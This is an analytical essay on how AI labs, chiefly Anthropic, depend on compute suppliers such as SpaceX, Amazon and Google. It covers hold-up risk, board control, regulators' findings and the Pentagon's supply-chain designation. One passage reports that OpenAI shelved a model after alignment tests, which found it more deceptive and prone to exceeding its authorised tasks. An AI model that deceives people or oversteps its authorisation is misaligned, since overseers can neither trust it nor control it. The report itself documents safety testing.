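In November the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast that if data centre capacity became scarcer, SpaceX could use the cancellation clause to end the contract and offer a new one at two to three times the current price. Anthropic, he argued, would have little choice but to accept. He expected scarcity because newly elected Democratic governors might end tax breaks for data centres and slow their construction. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called during the campaign for a pause in approving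 new ones. Musk replied that the clause also puts SpaceX at risk, since its revenue would fall if compute became cheap and plentiful. The exchange appears in 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report.

If SpaceX raised Anthropic's price, the cause could be scarcity rather than hold-up. The GPUs are standard, and Anthropic's code for them would also run in other data centres. SpaceX has built little that only Anthropic can use, and it told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage. If the price of GPU capacity doubled everywhere and SpaceX charged Anthropic the new market price, the increase would be due to scarcity.

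But Anthropic would have very little time to find a replacement if SpaceX ended their contract. SpaceX has to give only three months' notice. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. Until the replacement was available, Anthropic might have to limit customers' use of Claude or delay training, so it might pay SpaceX more than a new customer would to keep the compute. This dependence on timing, called temporal specificity, could make hold-up possible even with standard chips.

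Suppose that by next spring SpaceX could rent the same capacity to new customers for $4.65 billion a month, 50 per cent more than Anthropic pays now, but asks Anthropic for $6.2 billion, twice the current price. Scarcity would explain the first $1.55 billion of the increase, because another customer would pay the $4.65 billion. The other $1.55 billion would be hold-up. SpaceX's threat to cancel would be credible, because it would earn more from a new customer than it does from Anthropic now.

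SpaceX could sustain a doubled price only if Anthropic had few alternatives, because the cost of moving would not be enough to keep Anthropic from leaving for long. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated before Anthropic published its prospectus that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, or 2.4 to 4 months of Anthropic's payments under the original terms. If the price doubled, leaving would save Anthropic money within about four months, provided that it had somewhere to go.

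Musk is right that the clause exposes both companies. If there were too many chips, Anthropic could find cheaper ones and threaten to leave, while SpaceX would struggle to find another customer that large. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. During a shortage, however, Anthropic is more vulnerable, because SpaceX can find another customer much more easily than Anthropic can find another supplier.

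The terms do not seem designed around Anthropic's weakness. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Google has its own chips and cloud, so it would be a poor target for hold-up. SpaceX describes 90 days' notice as normal for its cloud contracts.

SpaceX also passed up an earlier chance to put pressure on Anthropic. The original terms would have allowed it to give notice from about August 2026, when compute was already scarce. Instead, the two companies expanded the deal and postponed the earliest notice date. Anthropic may have accepted a higher price per chip in return, but more chips must account for most of the increase in its payments. The June price was about $5.30 per GPU-hour, and $3.1 billion a month for the same number of GPUs would be about $13. A better test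 of whether SpaceX uses its position to press Anthropic will come in 2027, when any new price for Anthropic can be compared with what SpaceX charges new customers.

### How much suppliers depend on labs

Suppliers can depend heavily on a lab too. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with the revenue of seven suppliers:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
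|---|---|
| Nscale | about 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Nscale's figure is high because the company is new and its contract with Anthropic is about 23 times its revenue. The hyperscalers' figures are low partly because they have other businesses. Amazon's cloud division, for example, had revenue of about $129 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's minimum of about $11 billion a year is 8 to 9 per cent of that.

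Losing Anthropic's business would do serious harm to Nscale or Akamai but have little effect on the hyperscalers. Anthropic therefore has the most bargaining power over companies that supply relatively ordinary capacity, and less over Amazon and Google, whose chips are the hardest for it to replace. The two companies' large shareholdings in Anthropic reduce this imbalance.

CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, has been trying to rely less on Microsoft, which accounted for 62 per cent of its revenue in 2024 and a little over 70 per cent in the first half of 2025. During 2025 CoreWeave signed three contracts with OpenAI, worth up to $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion. These made OpenAI a large direct customer, although Microsoft was reportedly already using much of its CoreWeave capacity to serve OpenAI. CoreWeave also has a deal with Anthropic.

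In its first contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave gave the lab $350 million of its own shares. OpenAI would therefore lose money if it damaged CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy chips and needs reliable customers to repay its lenders. But the shares were worth only about 3 per cent of the contract's value, so they would not deter OpenAI from demanding much better terms. Take-or-pay payments give CoreWeave more protection, as does its ability to rent its standard GPUs to other customers.

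Getting a large share of its revenue from one customer does not by itself expose a supplier to hold-up. SpaceX gets a larger share of its revenue from Anthropic than Akamai does, but it could probably find new customers quickly while chips are scarce. If the shortage ended, GPUs given up by a large customer might stand idle for months, and the customer could use that risk to negotiate a lower price. Neoclouds are more vulnerable to this than hyperscalers because they have fewer other businesses.

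### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is also trying to rely less on cloud companies by leasing chips and data centres itself, a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. Other companies own the chips and buildings and run the sites, but Anthropic gets dedicated facilities and decides how to use them. Fluidstack is one of the companies that develop and operate the sites. The first data centre under the plan began operating in 2026, and Anthropic expects the plan to provide a growing share of its compute.

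Anthropic plans to secure buildings early and postpone the larger spending on chips. Global Data Center Hub points out that a building leased now can take whichever chips are available when it is ready. This gives Anthropic some bargaining power over chip makers, because it does not have to choose one when it signs the lease. The choice becomes harder to reverse once the building has cooling and networking to suit a particular chip.

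Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The Australian financial group Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, will own and pay for some of Anthropic's new US data centres, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*.

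The leases may protect Anthropic from a supplier that puts its own AI products first, since a landlord such as Macquarie, unlike the hyperscalers, has none. A dedicated site also gives Anthropic more of what Grossman and Hart call residual rights, which are the rights to decide how an asset is used when the contract doesn't specify.

Anthropic still depends on its old suppliers. Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic discussed getting Google's financial support for its data centre leases. Google also designs the TPUs that Broadcom leases to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes another deal, in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to pay for more than a gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic. Broadcom agreed to back $30 billion of this in case of default. The other $4.5 billion had no such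 backing, which suggests that some lenders are willing to rely on Anthropic's credit alone.

The longest commitments are for power. Some of Anthropic's arrangements for power and data centres last 20 years, require it to pay for compute whether or not it uses it, and set no limit on the fuel costs that suppliers can pass on. Some sites will have their own gas-fired power stations. Broadcom's chip leases last five years, so Anthropic could still be paying for a site after replacing its chips three times.

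This fits the theory that more specific assets need longer contracts. A power station built for one data centre has few other customers nearby, while SpaceX can offer its GPUs to almost any AI company. But power stations also last much longer than chips, so their owners would want long contracts even if they could easily sell the electricity elsewhere. The difference in contract length is therefore only weak evidence about hold-up.

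### Designing their own chips

Anthropic uses four chip families, all designed by other companies, while OpenAI has gone further by designing its own chip. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a partnership with Broadcom to deploy ten gigawatts of specialised AI chips. OpenAI designs the chips and the systems around them, while Broadcom helps develop them and provides the networking. The companies planned to begin installing them in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029.

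A lab with its own chip could have a better bargaining position with Nvidia even if the chip never replaces most of the lab's GPUs. Nvidia would have to consider how much work the lab could move to the new chip if GPU prices rose. As the worked example showed, though, an alternative may give little protection unless it is good enough to make switching worthwhile. A chip that is slow or years late would not change Nvidia's prices much.

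Designing a chip also creates new dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic will both rely on Broadcom, which can serve one lab while negotiating with the other. TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, AMD's, Google's and Amazon's, so buying all four gives a lab little protection if TSMC cannot produce enough. A company that designs a chip for one of TSMC's manufacturing processes would have to redo much of the design work before Samsung or Intel could make it. Nvidia handles that problem for labs that rent its GPUs, but a lab with its own chip has also made a relationship-specific investment in the manufacturer.

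## How dependence on suppliers bears on a lab's safety decisions

A supplier with bargaining power over a lab would normally use it to get a better price, but could also use it to influence how the lab handles safety. A lab has safety-relevant independence if it can delay a release, refuse a use of its models or slow development even when doing so would hurt a supplier. This independence allows a lab to be careful but does not ensure that it will be.

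Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it releases anything, so delaying a model would barely affect Amazon's income from those contracts. Amazon would lose more as a shareholder. At the offer price, a delay that took 1 per cent off Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $2.9 billion, roughly a quarter of an average year's minimum payment. The hyperscalers would also earn less from reselling Claude. A large stake discourages a supplier from overcharging the lab, but it also gives the supplier a reason to want quick releases.

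### Votes and board seats

Amazon and Google together own about 28 per cent of Anthropic, but they cannot use those shares to choose its directors. Strategic partners mainly hold Class N stock, which carries no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Shares that a supplier sells to an outsider generally gain votes, but the founders keep their 50.1 per cent.

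This structure protects Anthropic from its suppliers, but it does not guarantee caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, because it expects to lose to rivals if it slows down alone. If that is right, competition between labs may limit Anthropic's caution more than any supplier does.

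A supplier can also influence a lab without a vote on its board. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to accept, and Altman was back within days. The board had not given safety as its reason, and the staff might have revolted anyway. But Microsoft was one of the few employers that could offer them enough compute to continue their work.

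### What competition authorities found

In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether Google or Amazon had "material influence" over Anthropic. This is the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises. An investor can have it without any votes, for example because the company depends on the investor for money or supplies. The CMA may also consider whether the company would avoid certain strategies because it expected them to cause conflict with the investor. Such influence would be easy to miss because the investor doesn't have to make a threat.

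The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no board seat, and the companies' agreements did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for decisions. Google had a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors had similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA also reviewed many internal documents and found a lot of contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters, but no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests in its commercial policy. It thought Anthropic had arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company.

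The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon had similar consultation rights, and a right to early notice of any possible change of control over Anthropic so that it could make a counteroffer. *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* explains that the CMA had no power to review the deal because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not have a large enough share of any UK market. Amazon denied having material influence, but the CMA considered that compute and distribution agreements could create it if they made a lab dependent enough, according to *CMA decides that Amazon/ Anthropic does not qualify for investigation* (2024), a blog summary of the full decision.

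The Google decision is the best evidence that a supplier's investment had not given it hidden influence, because officials looked for such influence in private documents. However, they were studying commercial policy rather than safety, and Anthropic's ties with both companies have since grown much larger. Amazon's investment alone had more than quadrupled by June 2026. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in worldwide revenue in the first half of 2026, so it would very likely pass a £70 million UK turnover test today.

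Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used legal orders to obtain information about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They asked about decisions on new products and oversight rights, among other things. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that some cloud companies had obtained exclusive or preferential treatment, and potential influence through board seats and consultation rights. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. Staff thought these commitments, together with technical barriers, could make it harder for a lab to change provider or use several.

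The FTC staff also found that cloud companies could see sensitive information about their partners, including finances, customers' usage and how models were developed. They worried that the cloud companies might use it to build competing products. This information could also help a supplier judge when a lab was short of money or compute and least able to refuse a request. But the staff were describing what the partnerships made possible. They warned that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and that not every term applied to every partnership.

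### Musk's statement about reclaiming compute

Early in 2026 Elon Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic", but in May SpaceX leased it a data centre. Musk wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) reproduces the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* and points out that Musk himself would presumably decide what counted as harm.

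There seems to be no public confirmation that the contract gives SpaceX such a right to reclaim compute. The press release did not mention one, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that it was unclear whether the contract included one. SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice once the current initial periods end, so a separate right would matter mainly if SpaceX could use it immediately or before those periods end.

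A clause like the one Musk described would target harmful conduct rather than caution. SpaceX also has little direct reason to object if Anthropic delays a model, since Anthropic pays it by the month. But "harm humanity" is vague, and SpaceX sells a rival model, Grok. Musk could object to Claude's refusals or opinions by calling them harmful. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, put the chance of the deal lasting two years at 80 per cent and thought the main risk was that Musk might change his mind. So far, SpaceX has increased the compute it supplies to Anthropic.

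### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

In the clearest documented case of outside pressure on a lab's safety limits, the pressure came from a customer, the US defence department. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from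 the appeal court's opinion.

The department also worried about depending on a supplier, much as a lab worries about depending on its cloud provider. It argued that neither the military nor its vendors could rely on a company that might "pull the plug" for ideological reasons, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The defence company Lockheed Martin told reporters that it expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models (Fortune, 2026).

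Hegseth announced that the military's contractors and suppliers could not work with Anthropic at all, according to Communicate Online's *Google, Microsoft continue non-defense work with Anthropic after Pentagon blacklist*. The ban that followed was much narrower. Under the ban he announced, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, since all three do business with the military. Anthropic could have lost its sales through their marketplaces and most of its compute, which it could not have replaced quickly.

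Amodei said that the formal notice was narrower, covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their military contracts. By April, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. President Trump also ordered civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the government's central purchasing agency removed Anthropic from its main list of approved suppliers, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*.

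All three hyperscalers kept working with Anthropic. Microsoft told CNN that its lawyers had concluded that the designation still allowed the company to offer Claude to everyone except the Department of War. Google and Amazon took the same position, and Amazon helped customers move their Pentagon work from Claude to other models on its cloud. Amazon even kept offering Claude through GovCloud, its service for government customers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

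The suppliers' later contracts are better evidence than these statements. Google signed its agreement to buy more Anthropic shares in March, the month of the designation. The minimum commitments to Google and Amazon began in April and May. The two companies would be unlikely to have agreed to supply Anthropic for seven to ten years if they had expected the government to make them drop it. Their investments also gave them a financial reason to adopt the narrower reading of the ban. In this case, being partly owned by its suppliers may have helped Anthropic keep its limits.

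The courts have disagreed about the designation, which rested on two laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims in the case about the first law, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law. The California ruling was still in effect then, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), but it did not undo that exclusion.

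Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had apparently not responded by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

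The two sides disagree over what counts as a supply-chain risk. The law refers to people who sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile actors, but the majority held that a supplier's motives do not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, objected that a contractor would then become a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association critical of the ruling, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it makes ordinary licence terms risky for any company that sells to the military. Cloud companies also have terms of use, so the ruling could make them less willing to support a lab in a future dispute.

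Anthropic kept both of its prohibitions despite the government's pressure, and lost the Pentagon's business. There is no public evidence that a compute provider asked it to relax them. But Anthropic avoided a much more serious loss partly because its suppliers chose to keep serving it, and because the formal order was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. A broader order that survived in court could put pressure on a lab through every large cloud company at once, and buying from several of them would then give the lab little protection.

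### How fixed bills affect slowing down

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments, as Kahn reports. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, much less than the about $70.7 billion of its purchases and leases that falls due in the year after September.

Slowing down costs a lab more if it has committed to paying for a fixed amount of compute, because it can't save money by using less. Suppose a slower schedule would cost a lab $10 billion in revenue but let it use $4 billion less compute. Slowing down would cost the lab $6 billion if it paid only for the compute it used, but $10 billion if it had already promised to pay for all of it.

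The lab could still use the spare compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Four-fifths of its compute spending therefore went on work that it could redirect without cutting off any users. As far as the public terms show, it could stop training a new model and give the chips to safety researchers. Prepaid compute makes safety research cheaper, but it also makes every other kind of research cheaper, including training a larger model.

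Anthropic could also afford a short slowdown. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion, it would take in about $67 billion over a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due, and it would still have to pay staff and other costs. But its savings at the end of September and the proceeds of its public offering come to roughly $220 billion. Even if Google withheld the entire $10 billion it has yet to invest, the loss would be less than 5 per cent of that sum.

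A slowdown lasting several years would be much harder, because about $830 billion of the commitments falls due later. If Anthropic ran short of money, it might have to ask its suppliers for lower payments or more time. They could demand something in return, such as a faster release. This is probably the most plausible way for commercial dependence to affect safety decisions, but it has not happened.

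OpenAI has shown that a lab with very large compute bills can still hold back a model. It has promised to spend $138 billion with Amazon alone. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

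The decision may not have cost OpenAI much. It could keep selling its existing models, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers would also have had good commercial reasons to dislike a model that deceived them or exceeded its instructions. The case shows that fixed bills do not force a lab to release every model it trains. A harder case would be a model that customers wanted, that failed a safety test they did not care about, and that the lab could not fix for a year.

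### Compute providers as a check on labs

Dependence on suppliers could also make AI safer, because someone outside a lab may need the power to stop it when it is being reckless. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, argues that compute providers should have legal duties to protect AI systems from theft and attack, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules. Providers are well placed to do this because there are few of them, and because they can often tell how much compute a customer is using, and whether it is training a model or running one, without reading the customer's data.

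Unlike the power that Musk described, the proposal depends on public rules. A provider enforcing a law would have to apply the same standard to every lab, and a lab could challenge its decision in court. A provider that sets its own standard can treat a competitor more harshly than a partner. The information that the FTC staff worried about would help a provider check a lab's conduct, but would also help it compete with the lab.

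Providers also have financial reasons to be lenient. If Amazon cut off Anthropic for breaking a safety rule, it could lose some of Anthropic's minimum payments and would reduce the value of its own stake in the company. That stake makes a threat to withdraw compute hard to believe, whether the dispute is over price or safety. A legal duty with penalties could change these incentives, but a voluntary policy probably would not.

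Some of the steps labs take against hold-up would make this kind of oversight harder. When a lab spreads its work over several clouds, each provider sees only part of it, so a regulator would have to combine their records to find the lab's total compute use. When a lab runs its own software on leased chips in a dedicated building, the landlord may know little beyond how much electricity the building uses. For sites like those under Anthropic Direct, the law would have to put the reporting duty on the lab or on the company that operates the chips.
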